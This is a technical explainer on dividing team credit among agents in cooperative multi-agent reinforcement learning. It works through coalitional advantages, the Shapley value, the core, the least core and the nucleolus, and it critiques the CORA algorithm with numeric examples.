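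Before CORA, *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defined this quantity for any subset of agents. The paper uses the zero average to prove that agents can update one after another without making the team worse, because an agent that keeps its old policy contributes exactly zero.

An early version of the CORA paper had the outsiders take their single most probable action instead, so the scores no longer average to zero. Suppose each robot takes the main aisle 40 per cent of the time. Everyone's most probable choice is then the side aisle, so A scores 18 − 12 = +6 for the main aisle and 0 for the side aisle, an average of +2.4 under A's policy. With the others' real policies, the scores are +0.624 and −0.416, which average to zero. The early version scores the main aisle about ten times as high because it ignores how often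 the others go there.

### Two examples with two agents

Ji and colleagues motivate their method with two small examples, which come down to these coalitional advantages:

| Who keeps the sampled action | One good part | Good only as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | +5 | −5 |
| Agent 2 alone | −5 | −5 |
| Both | −5 | +5 |

The following game produces the "one good part" column. Two agents each toss a coin to decide whether to press a button. The team gets 15 if agent 1 presses and agent 2 doesn't, and −5 otherwise, so V is zero. If both press, the shared advantage is −5 for each of them, and agent 1 becomes less likely to press even though pressing was the right action for it.

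Counterfactual credit already avoids this problem. In Foerster and colleagues' formula, agent 1's credit is −5 minus the expected result if it had tossed its coin again while agent 2 still pressed. That expected result is also −5, so agent 1's credit is 0. For agent 2 the expected result is +5, so its credit is −10 and it gets all the blame. The example is a valid objection to the shared advantage, but it doesn't show that coalitions are needed. No two-agent example could, because there are no groups between one agent and the whole team.

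Ji and colleagues want more than to spare agent 1. They argue that its credit shouldn't fall far below +5, because pressing would have worked well with agent 2's usual behaviour. The shared advantage also gives agent 1 this credit on average. When agent 1 presses, the team gets 15 half the time and −5 half the time, which averages +5. In general, an agent's shared advantage, averaged over its teammates' actions, equals its one-agent coalitional advantage, so the unfair penalty is only noise.

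In the "good only as a pair" column, each action looks bad when judged alone, but the pair is good. When the agents play the pair, the shared advantage gives each of them +5 and counterfactual credit gives each +10. The climbing game follows the same pattern under random play, where X scores −2.89 for either agent alone and +14.44 for both together. A method that scores each agent's action separately and adds up the scores would miss the pair's value.

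In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) estimate credit by fitting a simple model to the rewards in a batch. They tested this in a game where two agents each pick one of four actions, the second after seeing the first's choice. The team gets +1 if both choices are odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. When the model had a separate term for each agent, the team's regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward during training) was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 with plain shared credit. Adding a term for every pair of actions lowered it to 0.084. So when the reward depends on combinations of actions, dividing credit among individuals can work worse than not dividing it.

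### Punished for a teammate's exploration

A shared advantage can also cause the opposite problem by penalizing agents that were already acting optimally. Ji and colleagues describe a team whose usual joint action is the best one. When a few agents try something new and the result is terrible, the shared advantage makes the other agents less likely to repeat their correct actions.

Suppose the two players of the climbing game have nearly solved it, each playing X 90 per cent of the time and Y otherwise. They average 3.58 a round. In one round the row player plays X, the column player tries Y, and they get −30. Both players receive the shared advantage of −33.58, even though the row player's X was right.

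Counterfactual credit is much smaller here but still has the wrong sign for the row player. It is computed with the column player's Y held fixed, and against Y the row player would have done better by also playing Y. The row player's usual behaviour would have averaged −26.3 against Y, so X gets −30 + 26.3 = −3.7. The coalitional advantage of the row player alone is averaged over the column player's usual play, so the slip doesn't affect it, and X gets 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 30 − 3.58 = +3.32. This example supports coalitional advantage better than either of the two-agent examples above.

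With more agents, counterfactual credit can also give no credit to a subgroup that acted well. Suppose four robots earn 16 if A and B lift a crate while C and D both step aside, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chooses its action by coin toss, V is 1. In one attempt, A and B lift, but C and D both stay in the way. Changing any one robot's action would still have earned nothing, so every counterfactual credit is zero. The coalitional advantage of A and B is 16/4 − 1 = +3, because C and D both step aside a quarter of the time.

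Coalitional advantage is easy to confuse with its mirror image, Zhao and Xie's group measure. They return the subgroup to its usual behaviour while everyone else keeps their actions, then subtract the result of that change from the actual result. For A and B this gives 0, because the attempt would have failed anyway. For C and D it gives 0 − 4 = −4. Their measure identifies the robots that spoiled the attempt, whereas coalitional advantage identifies those whose part was worth repeating.

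How much these unfair penalties matter depends on how well they average out. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the extra variance teammates add to an agent's update grows in proportion to the number of teammates and with the square of how much their actions matter. Deshmukh and colleagues saw this effect in games with a known reward. With two agents, shared credit had slightly lower regret than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125), but with ten agents its regret was higher (0.125 against 0.102).

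Developers of language-model teams still use shared credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective advantage. *s³* (2026) has eight teams attempt the same problem and gives every member of a team the same credit, based on how the team did compared with the other seven. *s³* argues that this comparison replaces individual credit. This is true in the button game, because every successful attempt includes a press by agent 1. The attempts in which it pressed therefore can't do worse on average than all eight, so the batch as a whole never pushes agent 1 away from pressing. If all eight fail, they get the same reward and nothing changes.

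Noisy penalties also have remedies other than better credit. *Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods* adds random noise to the training signal so that agents don't overfit to a small batch. The noise contains no information about who did what. On one StarCraft map, plain MAPPO won 3 per cent of battles, while a version with noise fed into its value network won all of them.

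### What a subgroup gains

"The subgroup gains" can mean two things. In cooperative game theory, which is where CORA's use of coalitions comes from, a coalition's value is what its members could earn together and keep without the other agents. A division of the total is stable if no coalition could do better by leaving. Papers on credit assignment often keep this language. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) models its credits on a basic salary plus a bonus, and concludes that no agent has an incentive to leave and form a separate coalition, since it wouldn't get a higher payoff.

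Under a team reward, no agent can leave and take a separate payoff. The +0.875 for robots A and C means that the team would expect to move 17 parcels, up from 16.125, if those two kept their aisles and B went back to tossing its coin. B's parcels still count toward that total, and A and C receive nothing of their own. Agents trained on one reward have nothing to gain by defecting, so coalition credit isn't what keeps them from doing it. The economic meaning applies only where designers give subgroups separate rewards.

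Ding and colleagues' stability proof doesn't always apply either, because it assumes a convex game, in which groups that join forces never do worse than they would separately. The robots break this condition because A and B score +0.125 each on their own and −0.625 together. Any guarantee for coalition credit has to allow for subgroups that interfere with each other, which affects how a rule can divide the team's advantage.

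### Good only while the others stay the same

A coalitional advantage depends on the outsiders' current policies, and those policies are changing too. Suppose all three robots pick the main aisle. The joint action is poor, at −1.125, yet each robot alone scores +0.125, because the main aisle is slightly better against two teammates who toss coins. If each teammate takes the main aisle with probability q, the main aisle beats the side aisle by

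6 − 16q + 9q²

parcels. At q = 0.5 that is +0.25, but above about 0.54 it is negative. Each robot's choice looks good only because the others haven't yet learned to make the same choice.

Ji and colleagues give a partial answer for errors in the critic. If the critic overrates a coalition, encouraging that coalition produces more experience of the combination, which corrects the estimate. The robots' problem is different because the critic is right about the current policies. The problem would probably still correct itself if the updates were small, because the main aisle becomes a worse choice as soon as the robots crowd into it.

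Large updates are more dangerous. In their trust-region paper, Kuba and colleagues give a game in which two agents each choose a number and the reward is the product. Agent 1's choices have a mean of −0.25 and agent 2's a mean of 0.25, both with a variance of 1, so the expected reward is −0.0625. If agent 1 draws 1 and agent 2 draws −1, each choice has an advantage of +0.3125 when averaged over the other agent's choices, but the joint action earns −1, an advantage of −0.9375.

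Each agent is right about which direction to move, provided the other stays put. Kuba and colleagues let each agent move its average by up to 1. If only agent 1 moves, to 0.75, the expected reward rises to 0.1875. If both move at once, to 0.75 and −0.75, it falls to −0.5625. Simultaneous shifts smaller than 0.5 would have raised the expected reward. The coalitional advantages were therefore correct, but the agents relied on them for too large a step. If agent 2 recalculates after agent 1 moves, it moves up to 1.25 instead of down to −0.75, and the expected reward rises to 0.9375.

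Updating agents one at a time takes longer, and every update uses data collected before the first one. The usual correction is to reweight the old samples to match the new policies, but Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the variance of this correction can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated. In teams that act in a fixed order, they avoid this by updating the agents in the same order. Each agent's credit then averages only over teammates who act later and haven't been updated yet. Agents that act simultaneously have no such order, so the agents outside a coalition can include some that have already been updated.

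The same dependence can make a subgroup's good part look bad. Suppose three agents earn 11 if all of them play X but lose 30 if exactly two do. If two agents play X together while the third still chooses at random among three actions, their expected reward is (11 − 30 − 30) / 3 = −16.3. This is low even though X is their part in the best joint action, so grouping them hasn't removed the relative overgeneralisation.

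## Rules for dividing the team's advantage

Coalitional advantages can't train anyone directly, because a policy-gradient update needs one credit per agent. An allocation rule turns the coalitional advantages into those credits. Ji and colleagues illustrate the problem with three agents whose joint action scored −2:

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
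| Coalitional advantage | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −2 |

If agents 2 and 3 had kept their actions while agent 1 drew a new one, the team could have expected 5 more than its average. Below, v(C) is the coalitional advantage of coalition C, and v(∅) = 0.

The shared advantage gives each agent −2, so the promising pair, agents 2 and 3, gets −4 in total. An agent's counterfactual credit is v of the whole team minus v of the team without that agent. Agent 1 gets −2 − 5 = −7, agent 2 gets −2 − 0 = −2 and agent 3 gets −2 − 1 = −3. Agent 1 now gets most of the blame, but the promising pair still gets −5 in total.

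These credits add up to −6 and −12. A policy gradient doesn't require a particular total, but the rules in this section come from cooperative game theory, where the usual task is to divide money, and most of them produce credits that add up to exactly the team's −2. Game theorists call this requirement efficiency. Efficiency doesn't guarantee a better learning signal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, point out that splitting the team's reward equally is efficient but leaves each agent with the same optimisation problem, up to a constant factor, as giving everyone the whole reward.

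### From one order to all orders

One way to divide the −2 is to add the agents one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. If agent 1 comes first, then agent 2, then agent 3,

v({1, 2, 3}) = v({1}) + [v({1, 2}) − v({1})] + [v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2})],

which is −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. Each term is an agent's marginal contribution to those before it. In their trust-region paper, Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's advantage breaks down this way in any cooperative task and for any order. The individual credits depend heavily on the order, though:

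| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −7 | −2 | 7 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −7 | 7 | −2 |
| Average | −11/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |

Kuba and colleagues base their one-at-a-time updates on this breakdown in two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, the second a relative of MAPPO. Both draw a new random update order at each iteration. If every order keeps a fixed chance of being drawn, the idealised procedure can settle only at Nash equilibria, which may still be poor, as in the climbing game. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds a series of algorithms on the same result.

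For a single sample, these algorithms calculate credits differently from the table. The first agent to update uses the whole team's advantage. For each later agent, the algorithm multiplies that advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the earlier agents' actions. If agent 1 updates first and its action becomes 10 per cent less probable, agent 2's credit for this sample is 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, even though its marginal contribution in that order is +2. HAPPO is therefore much closer to a shared advantage than readers might expect from its theory, although over many samples the reweighting correctly estimates what agent 2 can add to agent 1's new policy.

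Kuba and colleagues also interpret the breakdown as a way to find good joint actions. If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive marginal contribution, the joint action must be better than average. But this method can miss good combinations. Whichever of agents 2 and 3 goes first contributes −2, so a search that requires a gain at every step rejects the pair's actions before the second agent can add its 7.

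Averaging over all the orders gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Its usual formula groups together the orders in which the same agents come before agent i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ].

The sum runs over every coalition C that doesn't include i, |C| is the number of agents in C, and n is the size of the team. For agent 1, the sum is (1/3)(−1) + (1/6)(3) + (1/6)(2) + (1/3)(−7) = −11/6.

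Shapley arrived at the formula by asking what a fair division should look like. Only one rule meets all of these conditions:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the whole team.
- Symmetry: agents that play interchangeable parts get equal credit.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits in the two.
- The dummy condition: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

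The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry folds the last condition into the first and so lists three.

These are fairness conditions, and none requires a promising coalition to get a positive total. Agents 2 and 3 together get 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6. That is far better than −4 or −5, but it still makes their combination slightly less attractive, even though it was worth +5.

### Shapley credit in practice

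*Shapley Q-value* introduces SQDDPG, which uses an estimated Shapley value as each agent's critic. An agent's marginal contribution is the value of a coalition with the agent minus its value without the agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found learning the two values separately difficult and unstable, so they train a network to predict the difference and average its predictions over randomly drawn coalitions.

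*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) brings the Shapley value into Q-learning. Its coalition values assume that a coalition's members act as well as they can, whereas coalitional advantages keep the actions the members actually took. When every agent takes the action it rates highest, SHAQ gives each an equal share of the team's value, regardless of their roles. It needs to learn different weights only for other actions.

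The history-enhanced method of Ding and colleagues divides half of the team's value equally and half by Shapley value, because errors in estimated contributions can leave some agents with too little reward and make training unstable. In the three-agent example, this gives −5/4, −1/4 and −1/2. The pair's total falls from −1/6 to −3/4 because half of the value is now divided without regard to contribution. They also estimate contributions from stored experience, which they report is quicker and steadier than SQDDPG's approach of replacing every value in the algorithm with a Shapley estimate.

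In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the conditions instead of the formula, imposing efficiency, symmetry and linearity as constraints on what the agents learn. They also try a variant without efficiency, based on the Banzhaf index, which averages an agent's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. In the three-agent example, that index gives −3/4, 5/4 and 3/4. The pair gets +2, but the three credits add up to +5/4 even though the joint action scored −2.

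### The core and why it is often empty

The core approaches the problem from the coalitions' side. It is the set of all divisions that give every coalition at least its own value:

x₁ + … + xₙ = v(all agents), and the credits in C add up to at least v(C), for every coalition C.

A game may have many such divisions, one, or none. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, list the five inequalities that determine whether a game with three agents has at least one. The values of the three single agents must not add up to more than the total, and neither must the value of any pair plus that of the remaining agent. The values of the three pairs must not add up to more than twice the total, because each agent belongs to two pairs. The general version of this test, for any number of agents, is called balancedness.

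No division can satisfy every coalition in the three-agent example. The pairs' advantages add up to 1 + 0 + 5 = 6, but twice the total is only −4. The test also fails for {2, 3} and agent 1, whose advantages add up to 5 − 1 = 4, and for {1, 2} and agent 3, whose advantages add up to −1, because both sums exceed the total of −2.

Ji and colleagues say that the core "may even be empty" in tasks like these. In any task where the agents' actions interact, it must be empty for at least some joint actions, because coalitional advantages average zero. Suppose the core were non-empty at every joint action the agents might sample. The agents' individual advantages could then never add up to more than the team's advantage. Since that sum and the team's advantage both average zero, they would always have to be equal. The team's advantage would then be the sum of separate individual advantages, and the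 agents would have nothing to coordinate. For the three warehouse robots tossing coins, the core is empty in five of the eight combinations and non-empty in the three best ones, where exactly one robot is in the main aisle.

### When the Shapley value lies in the core

Some papers claim the advantages of both rules at once by assuming a convex game. A game is convex if, for any two coalitions C and D,

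v(C ∪ D) + v(C ∩ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D).

A game is convex exactly when no agent's marginal contribution shrinks as the group it joins grows. The three-agent example isn't convex, because agent 1 contributes −1 on its own but −7 when it joins the other two.

In a convex game, the Shapley value is in the core. When agents join one at a time, in any order, and each receives its marginal contribution, each member of a coalition C joins a group that contains all the earlier members of C and perhaps some outsiders. Because the game is convex, the outsiders never lower that member's marginal contribution, so the members of C together get at least v(C), the total they would have got on their own. Every order therefore gives a division in the core, and so does the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (Shapley, 1965) showed that in a convex game this average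 is the centre of gravity of the core's corners.

If a game is not convex, the Shapley value may or may not lie in the core. Dehez and Pacini give an example in which players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 25, 15 and 20 alone, and the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 40, 69 and 66. The core is non-empty if the whole team is worth at least 91, the Shapley value lies in the core if the team is worth at least 97, and the game is convex if it is worth at least 115. They calculate that, among three-player games that have a core and in which separate groups never lose by merging, the Shapley value lies in the core in 64 per cent, while only 30 per cent are convex. Inarra and Usategui (1993) had already found wider classes of games, such as "average convex" ones, in which the Shapley value always lies in the core.

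The papers introducing SQDDPG and SHAQ both define their convex games by requiring that coalitions with no members in common do at least as well together as apart. This property, superadditivity, is weaker than convexity and doesn't ensure that the Shapley value is in the core, or even that the core is non-empty. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes a vote in which any two of three players can win a prize of 1 and a single player gets 0. The game is superadditive, but its core is empty because every pair would have to receive the whole prize. The Shapley value gives each player 1/3, so each pair gets 2/3 when it could win 1 on its own.

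Ding and colleagues do state the full condition, but their theorem that the mixed division always lies in the core of a convex game is false. Suppose agent 1 is worth 10 alone, agent 2 is worth nothing alone, and together they are worth 11. Every division in the core gives agent 1 at least 10, but the mixed rule gives it 8, with 2.75 from the equal half and 5.25 from the Shapley half.

*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which brings SQDDPG and SHAQ into one theory, assumes a convex game when it argues that Shapley credit leads to the highest team value. In a task that needs coordination, coalitional advantages can't satisfy that assumption at every joint action, because every convex game has a nonempty core and theirs is empty for at least one joint action.

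### Making the largest shortfall as small as possible

If no division satisfies every coalition, the obvious next step is to relax the requirement. The ε-core contains the divisions that add up to the total and leave no coalition more than ε short:

credits in C add up to at least v(C) − ε, for every coalition C.

The slack, ε, is the same for every coalition. A division is always possible if ε is large enough, and the least core is the set of divisions possible at the smallest ε that allows any.

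It takes only a few lines to find the least core of the three-agent example. The credits add up to −2, so if agents 2 and 3 get at least 5 − ε, agent 1 can get at most −7 + ε. The other two pairs limit agent 2 to −2 + ε and agent 3 to −3 + ε. Adding the three limits gives

−2 ≤ −12 + 3ε,

so ε is at least 10/3. At exactly 10/3 every limit binds, and the only division left is −11/3, 4/3 and 1/3.

The nucleolus goes further when several divisions tie. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it to divide Q-values. The rule starts from each coalition's shortfall, which game theorists call its excess:

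e(C, x) = v(C) − (the credits in C).

The nucleolus makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Exactly one division meets this condition, and it is in the core whenever the core is non-empty.

The traditional definition of the nucleolus also imposes individual rationality, which means that no agent may get less than its own value. In this example, agent 1 can't go below −1, so the other two have to share −1, and the pair {2, 3} gets 6 less than its value. Making the remaining shortfalls as small as possible gives the division −1, 0 and −1. Without individual rationality, the nucleolus would be the only division in the least core.

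| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total for {2, 3} | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 9 |
| Counterfactual credit (COMA) | −7 | −2 | −3 | −5 | 10 |
| Shapley value | −11/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 | −1/6 | 31/6 |
| Least core | −11/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| Nucleolus with individual rationality | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6 |

Of these five rules, only the least core gives the promising pair a positive total. Ji and colleagues' own solution to the example is −4, 1 and 1 with a slack of 4. That satisfies the constraints and gives the pair 2, but it isn't in the least core, because a slack of 10/3 is enough. (CORA itself minimises the slack together with a penalty on uneven credits.)

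The least-core credits are also COMA's credits with 10/3 added to each. Both rules put most of the blame on agent 1 and rank the agents in the same order. Adding 10/3 makes the credits sum to −2 and changes agents 2 and 3 from punished to rewarded. The amount added depends on the whole joint action, including each agent's own action, so the argument that baselines cancel on average doesn't apply to it.

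Two agents aren't enough to compare the least core with the Shapley value. When their core is empty, the least core splits the shortfall equally between them:

x₁ = v({1}) − ½ [ v({1}) + v({2}) − v({1, 2}) ] = ½ v({1}) + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ].

The right-hand side is agent 1's Shapley value. In the button game, the individual advantages are +5 and −5 and the pair's is −5, so both rules give the agents 2.5 and −7.5, with a slack of 2.5. Ji and colleagues use this division to motivate the core, but it supports Shapley credit equally well.

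### Agents that cannot leave

Serrano presents the core as a prediction for settings where players can freely form groups. The standard model also assumes that outsiders can't stop a group from earning its value. But agents trained on a team reward, like the warehouse robots, can't leave and take a separate payoff.

Credit only scales an agent's update, and the agent doesn't receive it as income. Some papers on credit assignment still justify their rules by the risk that agents will leave. In the SHAQ paper, Wang and colleagues say that no agent has an incentive to deviate from the full team. Li and colleagues warn that an unfair division may make agents dissatisfied and lead them to leave their coalitions.

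A shortfall therefore measures how much less reinforcement a coalition's actions get than their coalitional advantage would suggest, not how tempted the coalition is to leave. Individual rationality also loses its purpose, and in the example it does harm because it protects agent 1 at the expense of the pair that chose well.

Ji and colleagues instead argue that promising actions deserve encouragement so that the agents explore them further. This is a claim about learning, and whether it is right depends on the task. Suppose each of the three agents can press a button or wait, and all three have just pressed. The two games below both produce exactly the coalitional advantages in the example, but each agent usually presses half the time in the first game and only 10 per cent of the time in the second.

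| Who presses | Reward if agents press 50% of the time | Reward if agents press 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −2 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | 12 | 5.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Only 1 | −8 | −1.4 |
| Only 2 | −22 | −3.2 |
| Only 3 | −20 | −3.1 |
| Nobody | 34 | 0.8 |

In the second game, the best joint action is for agents 2 and 3 to press while agent 1 waits. The least core encourages this, whereas the individual advantages of −1, −2 and −2 discourage every agent from pressing. In the first game, the best result comes when nobody presses, and the individual advantages encourage that. The least core's credits instead push agents 2 and 3 towards the outcome worth 12 and away from the one worth 34. No agent could then improve on 12 by changing its action alone, so the team could get stuck there.

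The least core returns the same credits in both games because its seven input numbers are the same. Protecting a coalition with a high coalitional advantage assumes that its actions are worth building on, and the core's stability theorems don't establish how often that assumption holds.

### The cost of considering every coalition

In their exact forms, the Shapley value, the least core and the nucleolus all require a value for every coalition. A team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one, so ten agents have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. These values also change with the state and the sampled actions, so the training algorithm has to estimate them again at every step it learns from.

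Sampling greatly reduces the computation needed to estimate the Shapley value. With n agents, one random order gives every agent's marginal contribution from n coalition values, and averaging over more orders brings the estimate closer to the exact value. Sampling only some of the orders adds noise to the estimate but does not bias it.

The least core is more fragile, because leaving out a coalition removes the constraint that protects it. In the three-agent example, leaving out only {2, 3} gives agent 1, which spoiled the joint action, between +2 and +3, while agents 2 and 3, which chose well, get between −4 and −5 together. The smallest possible slack also drops from 10/3 to 1/2, which makes this allocation look like an improvement.

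Ji and colleagues usually sample about half of the coalitions, which for three agents means three of the six that matter. If each is equally likely to be chosen, a sample misses any given pair half the time. Sampling half only postpones the problem of scale, because the number of coalitions still doubles with each added agent.

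## Core credit assignment: the algorithm and its guarantees

CORA turns the least core into a training algorithm. It keeps most of an ordinary central-critic method such as MAPPO and adds one job between collecting experience and updating the policies, which is to work out a separate credit for every agent at every time step. The steps are:

1. The agents sample actions from their current policies, and the team gets its reward.
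2. The algorithm samples some of the possible coalitions.
3. It estimates each sampled coalition's advantage by redrawing the outsiders' actions several times and averaging the critic's values.
4. Two critics make each estimate, and the algorithm uses the lower one.
5. A solver finds credits that add up to the team's advantage while keeping both the slack and the differences between agents small.
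6. Each agent makes a PPO update with its own credit.

The last step is standard PPO. If the clipping limit is 20 per cent, PPO stops reinforcing an action with positive credit once the action's probability has risen by a fifth. Clipping is useful here because a coalitional advantage is accurate only while the other agents' policies stay roughly the same.

### Estimating what a coalition is worth

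Averaging over the others' actions takes a lot of computation. With five agents, 15 sampled coalitions, ten redraws for each and two critics, a single time step requires 300 critic evaluations. Ji and colleagues can avoid the redraws with a critic that is quadratic in the agents' actions, meaning that each term in its formula involves at most two agents. The agents draw their actions independently, so the average of a product of two agents' actions is the product of their averages. The algorithm can therefore put in each outsider's average action (its action probabilities, if actions are discrete) and get the exact average in one evaluation. If a continuous action appears squared, the formula also needs that action's variance.

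The shortcut is exact for the critic, but the critic may not represent the task accurately. Suppose a team receives a reward of 1 when robots A, B and C all lift a fridge and nothing otherwise, a fourth robot makes no difference, and each robot lifts 10 per cent of the time. When A, B and C all lift, their true coalitional advantage is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. The best quadratic fit to experience from these policies puts it at 0.27, because it has no term for three robots acting together. It still gets the advantage of every single robot and every pair exactly right. A quadratic critic is therefore reasonable when agents interact in pairs, but poor for the larger groups that motivate coalition credit.

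The two critics address a different error, which is that learned values are sometimes too high. The least core is sensitive to this because the coalitions whose constraints are hardest to satisfy determine the credits. If 30 coalitions are all worth nothing and the critic is off by +1 or −1 at random, it will almost certainly value at least one of them at +1. Taking the lower of two estimates makes such overestimates less likely, but it introduces a bias the other way. If each critic is independently off by +1 or −1, the lower estimate is too low by half a point on average. This bias is largest where the critics disagree, which probably includes the new combinations that CORA is supposed to encourage.

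If the critic overrates every coalition by the same amount, the slack rises by that amount and the credits stay the same. But errors that differ between coalitions can distort the credits. In the three-agent example, agents 2 and 3 form a pair worth +5. If the critic underrates that pair by 1 and overrates each of the other two pairs by 1, the total credit of agents 2 and 3 under the least core falls from 5/3 to 1/3.

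Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, give a general limit on this damage. They study how to pay creators whose work a language model draws on, but the mathematics also applies here. If no coalition's estimated value is off by more than δ, credits from the estimated least core leave each coalition short by at most the true least slack plus 2δ. The bound depends on the worst error because a critic with a small average error can still produce bad credits. In one of their examples, the true value is 1 for any coalition that contains the whole first half of the players, but the estimate also gives 1 to any coalition that contains the whole second half. With 20 players, the estimate is wrong for only about one coalition in a thousand, yet the least slack rises from 0 to 1/2 because each half now appears to deserve the total value.

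### Small slack or even credits

The least core can contain many divisions, so an algorithm needs some way to pick one. Ji and colleagues give an example in which three agents earn an advantage of 9 by acting together and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Giving agent 1 all 9 satisfies every constraint with no slack, but it leaves the other two without any encouragement for actions that were just as necessary. CORA therefore penalises uneven credits. In an early version of the paper, the solver minimises

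ε + Σ (Aᵢ − A/n)²,

where A is the team's advantage and n the number of agents. This picks 3, 3 and 3.

The penalty has a side effect, though. It applies even when there is no tie to break, so the solver can accept more slack in exchange for more even credits. Here is what happens in the three-agent example, whose joint action scored −2, when the penalty is multiplied by different weights:

| Weight on the penalty | Credits of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Total for the promising pair | Slack |
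|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 or less | −11/3, 4/3, 1/3 | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| 1/8 | −10/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 4/3 | 11/3 |
| 1/4 | −2, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | −1, −1/2, −1/2 | −1 | 6 |

At a weight of 1, as in the formula above, the pair that CORA should protect gets a negative total credit. Its credits are less negative than the −4 it would get from a shared advantage, but both agents still become less likely to repeat their actions.

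The result also depends on the units of reward, because the slack grows in proportion to the rewards and the penalty grows with their square. Dividing every reward by ten leaves the task unchanged but has the same effect as cutting the weight to 1/10. The pair's total then becomes positive, at 0.15 compared with a coalitional advantage of 0.5. Anyone using this formula would have to rescale the advantages or tune the weight for each task.

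This is easy to fix by working in two stages. In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021), who use the least core to value training data and input features, first find the smallest possible slack, then choose the division with the smallest sum of squares among those that achieve it. Harris and colleagues do the same. This still gives 3, 3 and 3 in the example with an advantage of 9, and it gives the promising pair its full 5/3 whatever the units. It means solving two problems at each time step instead of one, which seems worthwhile to get credits that don't depend on the units.

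### What coalition sampling preserves

Theorem 11 in the CORA paper justifies using only some of the coalitions. It follows a result by Yan and Procaccia. Take

m = O( (n + 2 + log(1/Δ)) / δ² )

coalitions at random and solve for the credits using only those. With probability at least 1 − Δ, the credits then satisfy the constraints of all but a share δ of coalitions. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

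The number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of agents, which is a great saving for large teams. For small teams, however, the formula is no help. Suppose we want at most 10 per cent of the constraints violated, with 95 per cent confidence, and take the missing constant to be 1:

| Agents | Samples from the formula | Coalitions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1,024 |
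| 20 | 2,500 | 1,048,576 |

With five agents, using every coalition would take far less computation. If the team samples 15 of them, the same formula allows about 80 per cent of the constraints to fail. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments. They confirmed that sampling more constraints satisfies more of the full set, but noted that nobody had examined the constant, which matters when there are few players. They suspect that the constant also grows with the range of the values.

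The guarantee limits the share of constraints that fail, but not which ones. Ten agents have 10 single-agent coalitions and 45 pairs, which together make up 5.4 per cent of all coalitions. Under uniform sampling, credits that violated all 55 of these constraints could still meet a target of at most 10 per cent violations. Yan and Procaccia point out that the designer may choose any sampling distribution, and the guarantee then holds for that distribution. A designer who cares about pairs can sample them more often, but this weakens the guarantee for larger groups.

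The theorem doesn't limit how far short an unsampled coalition can fall, either. The promising pair falls at least 9 short when the sample misses it. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), which applies the least core to the inputs that influence a model's output, similarly reports that sampling can make harmful inputs harder to identify even when useful ones remain easy to spot. For a team of agents, the equivalent would be failing to identify the agent that spoiled the joint action.

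CORA's penalty weakens the result further. Yan and Procaccia's version measures shortfalls against the true minimum slack, which works because removing constraints never raises that minimum. With the penalty, CORA's solver may return a larger slack in exchange for more even credits, as it does in the table of weights, so its guarantee holds only for the slack it returns.

Ji and colleagues' tests are more encouraging than the formula. In a game with five agents, they sampled 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the 30 coalitions other than the empty one and the whole team. Larger samples generally helped, mostly early in training, but 10 or 15 still gave competitive results. They also solved 20 randomly generated problems with seven agents. Smaller samples saved a lot of time, and the solutions violated somewhat more constraints, but the minimum stayed close to that of the full problem. This is weak evidence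 that the credits are good, because dropping a crucial constraint can make the minimum look better. Random problems are also unlikely to depend on one particular pair, as the three-agent example does.

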